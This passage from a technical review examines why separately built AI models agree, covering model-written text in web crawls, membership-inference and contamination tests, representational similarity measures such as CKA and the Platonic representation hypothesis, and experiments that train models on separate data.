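Recent crawls also contain a lot of model-written web text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. It estimates that 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The overall share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous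 two years.

Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its counts using texts of known origin and snapshots from before 2022. Even after correction, the AI-written share for different groups of sites in 2019 is between 0.8% and 4.9%, though language models had written almost nothing on the web by then. The increase of 21.7 percentage points since December 2021 is therefore a safer figure than the total.

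These are shares of pages, not of training tokens, and a page that a model only edited counts as much as one it wrote entirely. A developer who filters for well-known sites gets less model-written text, because it appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most linked-to sites, compared with 27.5% on the least linked-to. Even so, two companies that use a 2026 snapshot will both train on text by earlier assistants, which was hardly possible with a 2019 snapshot. Outsiders can't calculate the amount for a particular closed model without knowing its snapshots and filters.

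### Why membership inference disappointed

When the training data is secret, outsiders have to judge from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in it. This is called *membership inference*. A low loss on the text might mean that it is a *member* of the training data, but it might just mean that the writing is simple. Some tests try to correct for this by subtracting the loss of a second, reference model, or by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size. Another test, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens.

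Researchers usually score these tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Early studies reported values above 0.7, but Duan and colleagues got very different results depending on how they chose the non-members. This table shows their AUCs for a Pythia model with 12 billion weights:

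| Test | Wikipedia articles from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss minus a reference model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |

The members, meaning the articles Pythia was trained on, all came from before March 2020. Pythia's loss was higher on newer articles because they mention people and events absent from its training data. This would be true whether or not it had trained on any particular older article, so the tests were mostly detecting the age of the text.

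Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same flaw in all six evaluation datasets they examined, which researchers had put together after the models' training. In each, a classifier that only counted words, without consulting any model, found strong differences between members and non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that two sets can match on average and still be easy to tell apart by their most unusual documents.

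Without such differences, a single document leaves little trace, because developers typically train on most documents only about once. A more powerful test uses many reference models, like the shadow models in the distillation test. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that this can beat guessing on pretrained models, though training the reference models again takes a lot of compute.

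Reference models are a particular problem for finding *shared* text. If the reference model also trained on the passage, its loss on that passage falls along with the tested model's, and subtracting one from the other cancels the evidence. Duan and colleagues point out that separately collected web corpora overlap, so it is hard to find a reference model that did not train on the passage.

Nik Khah measured the effect of exposure while keeping the sentence the same. For each of the 747 sentences, the experiment compared the difference in loss between an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model with the difference in how often their corpora contained the sentence. The model that had seen a sentence more often had a slightly lower relative loss, but exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. The rank correlation within each book was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion weights, where −1 would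 be a perfect relationship. For models of about 13 billion, it was −0.07, which wasn't statistically significant.

A simple loss test did much better on 12 famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies in OLMo-mix, with an AUC of 0.83. But famous lines are common in every large corpus, so their low loss can't show whether a model has seen them unusually often. Nik Khah also compared ordinary sentences with versions that replaced one word with a near-synonym. The models strongly preferred the originals, but the preference was about the same for sentences with one copy as for those with a hundred. So a preference for an author's exact wording is poor evidence that a model trained on it.

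### Testing whole datasets

Weak evidence from single documents can add up, as the scores on 500 questions did in Chen and Du's test for distillation. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) therefore proposes testing whole datasets instead of single texts. Small differences in date or topic between members and non-members also add up, so the two groups have to match even more closely than in tests of single texts.

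The ordering test does not need separate non-members. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* to detect *contamination*, meaning that a benchmark's questions got into the training data. If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. A model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which.

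The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order, records its probability under the model, and repeats this for many shuffled orders. The p-value formula is the same as in the reordering test for weights, so the p-value is 0.01 if the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffled orders. To get smaller p-values with less computation, Oren and colleagues split the questions into about 50 blocks. In each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then test whether the average difference across blocks is greater than zero.

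They checked this by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten planted benchmarks. The test missed all three that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. In another experiment, detection became reliable when a benchmark appeared about four times. When they tested five public models on eight benchmarks, nearly all results were negative. The main exception was one science benchmark for Mistral 7B, with *p* = 0.001, which is borderline after so many tests.

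The test can show that two models trained on the same file. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used it on multilingual benchmarks and flagged the same four for the instruction-trained versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. All three models may have trained on those benchmarks, but the test could also flag a benchmark whose published order wasn't arbitrary. One of the four, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph, and any competent model may assign them higher probability when they are next to each other. Gemma's base model wasn't flagged, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Oren and colleagues check for this problem by running the test on a control model that can't have trained on the benchmark, and the multilingual results need the same check.

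A negative result doesn't rule out exposure either, because a model may have trained on the questions separately or in another order. The test also needs the probability the model assigns to a long text, which many closed models' interfaces don't provide. A leaked file with a correct answer key would mainly explain shared correct answers, not why text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong ones.

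### Auditing closed models in 2026

Four tests that use only a model's answers did badly in an April 2026 comparison, with AUCs from 0.42 to 0.57. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral and Llama 3.1. The models had to fill in a missing name, pick the original passage from a set that included paraphrases, continue a passage, or rank passages by how likely they were to come from a named document.

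Models can often guess which passage is the original without having seen it, which makes any effect of memory hard to detect. Claude picked the original passage for 92% of research papers from 2020, which the researchers assumed but could not confirm were in its training data, and for 82% of papers published after its training ended. The study's Wikipedia comparison used old and new versions of the same articles, so many of the "unseen" passages probably contained text the models had seen.

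Lau and colleagues got much better results in November 2026 by testing whole datasets. They give a model the beginning of a document and ask for the next token, then ask again with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed before the text. The extracts usually help with unfamiliar text, but they help less with text from the training data and more often turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one example, a patent from Pythia's training data, the extracts helped 2 predictions and hurt 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent from 2025, they helped 10 and hurt 1, for a score of 0.09.

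They compared this method with others on 11 open base models, using newer datasets as the unseen ones. Because that could repeat the old problem with dates, they also fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets, which made 56 test models. The table gives the AUC for telling seen datasets from unseen ones:

| Method | What it needs | Base models | Random exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | Answers only | 0.952 | 0.858 |
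| Continuing a passage word for word | Answers only | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| CoDeC, a similar method using probabilities | Probabilities | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Loss | Probabilities | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Loss adjusted for compressed size | Probabilities | 0.759 | 0.550 |

The method in the last row scores close to chance when exposure is random, so much of its earlier success probably came from differences between the datasets. The two methods that add extracts still perform well. However, the random experiment is easier in one respect, because fine-tuning on a few small datasets leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. A word-based classifier also scored 0.718 on the base models' datasets, so some of the 0.952 could still come from the datasets' dates and topics.

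The method failed on closed models. The Claude results can't be interpreted because the audit depends on the model continuing a document, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead. Even when Lau and colleagues placed each document's opening at the start of Claude's reply, 93% of replies without the extracts were in an assistant's voice. Opus produced the correct next token at only 0.5% of positions and Sonnet at 1.2%. Most changed predictions therefore reflected a switch between continuing the document and talking to the user. Opus's score of 1.00 on a set of maths problems, the highest possible, came from three changed predictions in a single document. Lau and colleagues don't treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

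Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models gave more usable replies, but their scores for older datasets were close to those for text from 2026. Kimi scored 0.49 on Wikipedia articles from the Pile and 0.46 on Reddit posts from 2026. The similar scores don't show that Kimi hadn't trained on Wikipedia. Strong models predict so much ordinary text correctly that the extracts change few predictions, so the test has little to measure.

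Outsiders have no reliable way to estimate how much training text two closed assistants share. The assistants' developers could give an auditor MinHash codes for their documents, and the auditor could publish the overlap without publishing the text.

### From exposure to cause

Even proof that both models trained on a document wouldn't show that the document made them agree. Its effect on agreement is

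$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{both trained on it}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{neither did, all else equal})$$

Corpus searches and membership tests can show that both models trained on it, but they can't supply the second probability. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and their tool finds the same words in at least ten training documents. Removing any one of those documents from the training data would probably not change the answer. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of an answer.

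One way to estimate a shared source's effect on agreement is to compare models from before and after the source appeared. Suppose two companies' models trained before an encyclopedia was published agreed on 40% of questions about its claims, and their successors, trained afterward, agree on 70%. If agreement on equally hard questions outside the encyclopedia rose from 40% to 55%, general improvement probably explains 15 points of the increase and the encyclopedia might explain the other 15. This assumes that agreement on both sets of questions would have risen equally without the encyclopedia. Outsiders can do this with closed models if the older versions are still available and web search is off.

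Rare facts are more informative than common ones, since thousands of pages could have taught both models the capital of France. If both models' training corpora are public, an investigator can find obscure claims that appear in both corpora, in only one, or in neither, and match them for difficulty. If the models agree much more on claims found in both corpora, shared text is a likely cause. The comparison should include wrong claims, because models can agree on a true claim by each working it out. Nik Khah's counts would help in choosing the claims, but a faint effect on the loss of whole sentences doesn't show how strongly exposure affects answers to questions.

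**Invented material** rules out the possibility that the models learned the answer from the world. A researcher could publish pages about a fictional river and choose its length at random from 1,000 values. If two later models both give that length and their predecessors didn't, the pages almost certainly influenced both, though one model might have picked up the number from the other's output. If the models don't give that length, that is only weak evidence that they weren't trained on the pages, since Oren and colleagues' test couldn't detect benchmarks that appeared only once in training. The experiment can show that shared text can produce agreement, but not that it caused an existing agreement. To test that, developers would have to remove the suspected source and retrain, as researchers do with small models when they control the overlap.

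## Comparing internal representations

Two models can give the same answer and still organise their inputs differently, so some researchers compare the numbers that models compute before they answer. Outsiders can record these numbers for open-weight models, but they need the developers' help for closed assistants. Developers could run an agreed set of inputs through each model and share only a table showing how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs, without revealing any weights.

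### Distances instead of coordinates

Researchers compare two models' representations by looking at how each model arranges the same inputs, for example whether both place "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "bus". Comparing the representations number by number doesn't work, because training can put the same feature in any hidden unit, and one model may use 2,000 numbers for each input where another uses 5,000.

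*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), starts with a table for each model. The entry for inputs *i* and *j* is

$$K_{ij} = (x_i - \bar{x})\cdot(x_j - \bar{x})$$

where *x*ᵢ is the representation of input *i* and *x̄* is the average over all inputs. The entry is large when both inputs differ from the average in the same direction. If *L* is the second model's table, then

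$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's representations doesn't change it.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores the size of the distances. For each of *n* inputs, it takes the *k* nearest other inputs in model A and in model B, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

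$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose two models each represent five words with a single number, and *k* is 2:

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 50 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | 1 | 41 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 48 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
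| car | 10 | 14 | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 0.5 |
| bus | 12 | 20 | car, cat | car, wolf | 0.5 |

The average overlap is 0.8, compared with 0.5 by chance. CKA is 0.86, mostly because both models separate the animals from the vehicles. But if *k* is 1, the overlap falls to 0.4, because the nearest word to "dog" is "wolf" in one model and "cat" in the other. Two models can therefore have a high similarity score and still differ in the details.

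### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The paper compared 78 vision models on 1,000 pictures of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks agreed more with each other about which pictures were most alike, as measured by how close together each model represented them.

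Differences in training data could explain part of that trend. Up to 56 of the 78 models trained on synthetic images, while the largest ones trained mostly on photographs. The capable models may have been alike partly because they all learned from photographs.

The best-known evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models, then checked whether neighbouring pictures had neighbouring captions. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models. The score reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours were shared, compared with about 0.1 of the ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

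"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. If there is a single best representation, larger networks are more likely to reach it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many of the strange ones that a large network could learn.

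None of these causes requires accurate training data, so they could lead models to share mistakes. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI researchers' preference for humanlike systems could produce convergence, and that systems built for a single purpose might not converge.

### Translating between models without paired examples

If two models arrange texts in the same way, a translator should be able to match their embeddings by shape alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with a translator called vec2vec. They trained it on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages, so the training data contained no matched pairs.

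Its training rewarded translations that a second network couldn't tell from real embeddings. Translating an embedding there and back also had to return roughly the original, and the similarities between passages had to stay about the same. The researchers then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether each landed closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. They did the same with medical records, and with 800 tweets:

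| Models compared | New passages, no translation | New passages, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on different base networks | 0% | 82–100% | 53–100% | 1–60% |
| Both built on BERT | 99–100% | 99–100% | 91–100% | 46–100% |

The BERT-based models' representations matched almost perfectly without translation. Networks that start from separate random weights have unrelated coordinates, so this match suggests that the models share weights, probably from the same copy of BERT. These pairs are therefore evidence of shared lineage and can't be used to test for convergence.

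The pairs with different base networks are much better evidence that separately trained models can arrange text in similar ways. The matching rates are more informative than the cosine similarities, which reached 0.92. For one pair, a simpler method scored 0.85 on cosine similarity but got no matches right, while vec2vec scored 0.87 and got 95% right.

The two sets of a million passages had none in common, but both came from one collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The models had also learned from overlapping kinds of web text before the experiment. The poor results on medical records suggest that the translation depends partly on the kind of text used to learn it. Results were also weaker with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together. Its matching rate ranged from 0% to 72%. Jha and colleagues call their findings "compelling evidence" for a strong form of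 the Platonic hypothesis. The findings are compelling evidence of shared structure, but the experiment doesn't test where that structure came from.

### Correcting for width, depth and chance

Unrelated models don't score zero on either measure. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is small when there are many inputs. For CKA, Gröger and colleagues show that it rises with the ratio of a model's width *d* (how many numbers it uses per input) to the number of inputs *n*. In the simplest case, where both models assign *d* independent random numbers to every input, the score is about

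$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated random representations have an expected linear CKA score of about 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Larger models tend to be wider, so their CKA scores could rise together even if they had learned nothing in common.

Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models give 576 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 80-layer models give 6,400.

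To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and recalculate the score. If the original analysis took the maximum over all layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the maximum again. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated representations would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

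$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and a raw score of 0.78 becomes zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on neighbourhoods rather than the whole geometry.

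### How detailed is the agreement?

In a small collection, an item and its nearest neighbour may not be very similar. If a collection has only two pictures of cars, a vision model and a language model will probably both pair them. In a larger collection, the vision model might match a picture of a car with others taken from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with others that name the same make.

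Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. With *k* = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. At *k* = 10, the two models share less than one neighbour in a hundred, but this is still thousands of times the chance level, so their representations remain related.

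The overlap stayed stable when *k* was kept at 1% of the collection's size. In a collection of 15 million pictures, that is 150,000 neighbours. The earlier studies used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement they found was fairly coarse.

Pairs of models that handle the same kind of input scored much higher in the large collections, from 0.35 to 0.62. But one of those pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which probably trained on the same text, so some of their advantage could come from shared documents.

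Koepke and colleagues also checked whether more capable language models still align more closely with vision models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, language models stronger than those in the 2024 study aligned less closely with vision models than the earlier trend predicted. On tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly held.

Language models also agree less about fine distinctions when compared with each other. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two models and correlates the rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences. It fell to 0.31 when only the closest 20% of sentences counted as neighbours, and to 0.10 when only the closest 0.5% or so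 did.

This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues' finding that local agreement was the kind that survived, but the two studies asked different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement rises as models become more capable, whereas Wu and Khosla asked how much a given pair agrees at each scale. The measures differ too, since two models can share the same ten neighbours but rank them differently. Part of the drop to 0.10 may also be statistical, because close neighbours are at similar distances, so small disturbances can change their order.

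*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links that the two trees share. After calibration, this score still generally rose with capability. Requiring the lengths of the links to match as well weakened the trend at both the local and global scales.

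The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of any tree, so it is less global than it sounds. In the five-word example, the trees share two of their four links, wolf–cat and car–bus, both of which join nearest neighbours. The only link between the animals and the vehicles is cat–car in model A and wolf–bus in model B. Counting only the links that don't join nearest neighbours would be a stricter test of global agreement.

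### Untrained networks as a baseline

Shuffling the inputs gives the score to expect from unrelated representations, and comparing untrained networks measures how much similarity comes from the networks' design and the inputs alone. The two results on untrained networks mentioned earlier seem to conflict. Usama and Chang found untrained networks more alike than trained ones (a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612), while Shang and colleagues found almost no similarity between untrained networks.

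Usama and Chang used 800 reasoning problems, and most of their models represent each input with thousands of numbers. That width could explain much of the 0.864, but it can't explain their other result, that untrained models also shared more neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). With *k* = 5, chance would give only 0.006.

The untrained networks must therefore have preserved some real features of the problems, most likely length, format and shared words, because random weights still tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The problems came from four tests with different formats, which would make such surface features prominent. Training may then make models less alike as each learns to emphasise different features. The result also depends on which layers are compared, since the trained models' middle layers scored 0.944.

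Shang and colleagues measured whether the step from one input to another points in the same direction in both models:

$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two models' representations of input *i*. Before comparing them, the researchers reduced both models' representations to the same number of dimensions and rescaled every direction to have equal variance, which stops a few dominant features, such as length, from determining the score. They then rotated one model's representations to fit the other's using a separate set of inputs, so the rotation has to work on inputs not used to fit it. Their inputs were also more uniform than four sets of test problems. Any of these differences could remove the surface similarity that Usama and Chang's untrained networks shared.

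After training, steps between concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average similarity of 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between language and vision models. So this measure reflects something the models learned. Another measure in the same study compared the offset between two models on different inputs. It gave high scores even for untrained networks, because it mostly reflects the difference between the models' averages.

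Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found both patterns in a single pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5:

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate the score. The chance formula supports this. The inputs were at most 48 words or phrases, and both models are about 800 numbers wide, so unrelated representations could score as high as 800/848 = 0.94. If a single dimension dominates each trained model, the effective width is about 1 and the chance level falls to 1/49 = 0.02. Both CKA results are therefore compatible with no relationship between the models, and the apparent advantage of untrained networks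 could come entirely from the different chance levels. Neighbour overlap is more convincing, but one pair of models and so few inputs can't establish a general rule.

An investigator should therefore run trained and untrained networks on the same inputs, shuffle the inputs in both cases, and report more than one measure. Models with highly similar representations can still give different answers. In Usama and Chang's study, pairs of models had a higher CKA on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered alike (0.906).

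### Common data or a common world?

Calibration tests whether two sets of representations are related at all. Shuffling breaks every connection between them, whether it comes from the world, shared documents or the design of the networks. Two models trained on the same web pages would score above the shuffled baseline even if everything on those pages were false.

Huh and colleagues' own mathematical argument shows why. For one family of training methods, they prove that the ideal similarity between two items *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

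$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the items occur close together in the data. Suppose one passage in 100 mentions carrots and one in 1,000 mentions night vision. By chance, one in 100,000 would mention both. If repeated stories about carrots helping people see in the dark raise this to one in 10,000, the similarity is log 10 ≈ 2.3. Any two models that learn these statistics well will link carrots with night vision, however exaggerated the stories are.

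Huh and colleagues connect the data to the world by assuming that every event produces exactly one observation and every observation comes from exactly one event, so frequencies in the data equal frequencies in the world. They acknowledge that real pictures and text don't meet this condition. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic hypothesis "unmotivated", partly because it is unclear what the shared model of reality is meant to be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality.

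Comparing vision models with language models rules out some explanations for their agreement, because a vision model that learns only from pixels can't pick up a stock phrase or a joke that chatbots often repeat. For example, Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in pictures and another from language models. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colour.

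Some vision models, however, learn partly from language. CLIP learned from captions and aligned more closely with language models than other vision models did. Its alignment fell after further training to classify pictures. Classifiers also learn from language, in the form of category names that people chose. The most informative comparisons use DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from pictures without captions or labels.

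Even vision models learn from pictures that people chose to take and publish. Wedding photographs and articles about weddings both put cakes near white dresses, and a photograph and an article may come from the same web page. A vision model and a language model could therefore learn the same association from separate files, even if cakes and white dresses rarely appear together outside weddings. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data.

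They also tested whether short captions were lowering the scores by giving the language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Scores rose with length but levelled off at 100–250 words. At that length, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level between vision models on CKA, which mostly reflects broad categories, but only 51–58% on RSA, which compares the full ranking of distances. The cross-modal evidence for a common world is therefore strongest for broad distinctions, such as that between dogs and buses, where human choices about what to record could also most easily produce agreement.

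Outsiders could make some progress with open-weight models by choosing cases where what people write differs from what has been measured. People write far more about deaths from sharks than the number of deaths would suggest, and far less about deaths from mosquito bites. If several models represent sharks as the deadlier animal, their agreement probably comes from what people write. If they all represent mosquitoes as deadlier, they may still have learned it from the same health statistics, so separating shared data from genuine convergence requires training models on different data.

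## Training models on separate data to see what still agrees

The most direct way to test whether a shared input causes models to agree is to control what goes into training. Researchers train pairs of models that share all, some or none of an input, then measure how much each pair agrees. Outsiders can do this with small models, but only a developer can do it with its own data on a model as large as a commercial assistant.

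### Varying how many examples two models share

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks whose training sets overlapped by a chosen proportion α. For image classifiers, they applied α within each class. If α is 0.3 and each model trains on 1,000 pictures of dogs and 1,000 of ships, the models share 300 pictures of each class, and each model has another 700 per class to itself. Changing α therefore changes how many examples the models share, but not the task or the number of pictures each model trains on.

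The team did this with classifiers on three sets of photographs, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, and small language models. For the language models, they cut either Shakespeare's works or the TinyStories collection into 80 blocks and divided the blocks between the two models.

The models' CKA scores rose steadily with the proportion of shared examples. This held for test data that resembled the training data and for unfamiliar data, such as pictures of house numbers. The few exceptions came from the network that redraws pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest was too small to learn much.

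Shared examples therefore contribute to similarity, but a rising line doesn't show how much similarity would remain without them. Measuring that requires the score at zero overlap and a baseline to compare it with. Suppose untrained networks score 0.50, trained networks with no shared examples score 0.80, and networks with identical training sets score 0.90. Training has then added 0.40, of which 0.30 occurs without shared examples. If the score at zero overlap were 0.50 instead, the line would be steeper, and shared examples would account for the entire 0.40 gain. Li and colleagues note that no particular CKA score counts as strong alignment, so interpreting their results requires the untrained and shuffled baselines described earlier.

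In this experiment, models whose training data has zero overlap still have a lot in common. Two separate blocks of Shakespeare can come from the same play. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so separate blocks of it come from the same models. These pairs reach the third level of independence, which is different documents of the same kind.

### Same pictures, different tasks

The team also did the reverse, keeping the data fixed and changing what the models had to learn from it. Every picture in a new dataset contained a coloured shape and a digit. Both models in a pair saw exactly the same pictures but learned to name different features:

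| First model names | Second model names | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Two features | Two features, one of them the same | 80 or 100 each |
| Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour | 800 each |

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, rose as the tasks became more alike. Two models with identical data can therefore differ because their developers trained them for different tasks, and a shared task can make models similar.

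But the tasks also became more detailed, which could explain part of the rise. A model that names only the shape can ignore the rest of the picture, but one that must also name the digit and colour has to represent nearly all of it. Comparing two models that both name only the shape would help separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of detail, because they share a whole task with only eight classes.

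Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more than data, partly because they come from different sets of pictures. Mutual information also measures how well one quantity predicts another, so it would be high even if full overlap reliably raised CKA from 0.90 to only 0.91.

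### Image generators trained on separate photographs

Diffusion models make a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two of them on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity portraits. They then gave both models the same starting noise and the same random choices at every later step, so any difference between the pictures had to come from the models.

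For a long stretch of training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Their outputs diverged when they began to memorise, as each model's faces grew more like the photographs in its own training set. The experiment builds on a 2023 study by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who compared models only at the end of training. Comparing them throughout training showed that the same two models can agree at one point and disagree later.

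The explanation lies in the function that the model learns, called the *score*, which gives the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. The score that would fit a particular training set perfectly has two parts:

$$g_1 = \bar{g} + \xi_1, \qquad g_2 = \bar{g} + \xi_2$$

Here *ḡ* depends only on the population that the photographs came from. The terms ξ₁ and ξ₂ depend on which photographs are in each set, and consist mainly of a sharp pull towards each photograph in the set. Networks learn the smooth part, *ḡ*, first, and while they have learned only that, the two models are nearly the same function.

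In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long this stage lasts, using small grey versions of the same celebrity portraits. Their models made good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs in the training set. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or about 614,000 steps for 2,048 photographs, leaving a long period when the pictures are good but not copied. With about 330 photographs, copying would begin as soon as the pictures became good. The exact times depend on the network, but Favero and colleagues also found that the delay grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

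They found the same delay in diffusion models that write text. In that experiment they measured copying but did not compare two models trained on separate texts. Whether such models would write nearly identical passages is still unknown.

The experiment shows that no particular photograph was necessary for the agreement, but what the faces have in common limits the conclusion. Both sets came from the same collection of celebrity portraits, in which smiles, make-up and flattering light are probably more common than in everyday life, and both models would learn these patterns. The collection also has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, so some people may appear in both sets.

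Splitting a collection at random removes very little of what its items share. If a proportion *f* of the photographs have some feature, the chance that a random set of 2,048 contains none of them is about

$$(1-f)^{2048}$$

A random set of 2,048 photographs has about a one-in-a-billion chance of containing no example of a feature found in 1% of photographs. For a feature found in one photograph in 2,048, the chance is 37%. So training models on separate sets of this size can keep only rare features from some of them. The web is so much larger that even rare claims end up in both halves of a split. If a myth appears on one page in a million and a researcher splits ten billion pages in half, each half will contain it about 5,000 times.

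### Same text, different random seeds

Models can also disagree after training on exactly the same text. A *random seed* is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 extra training runs of the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the seeds at each size. They measured the difference between two models' next-token probabilities, *p* and *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

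$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

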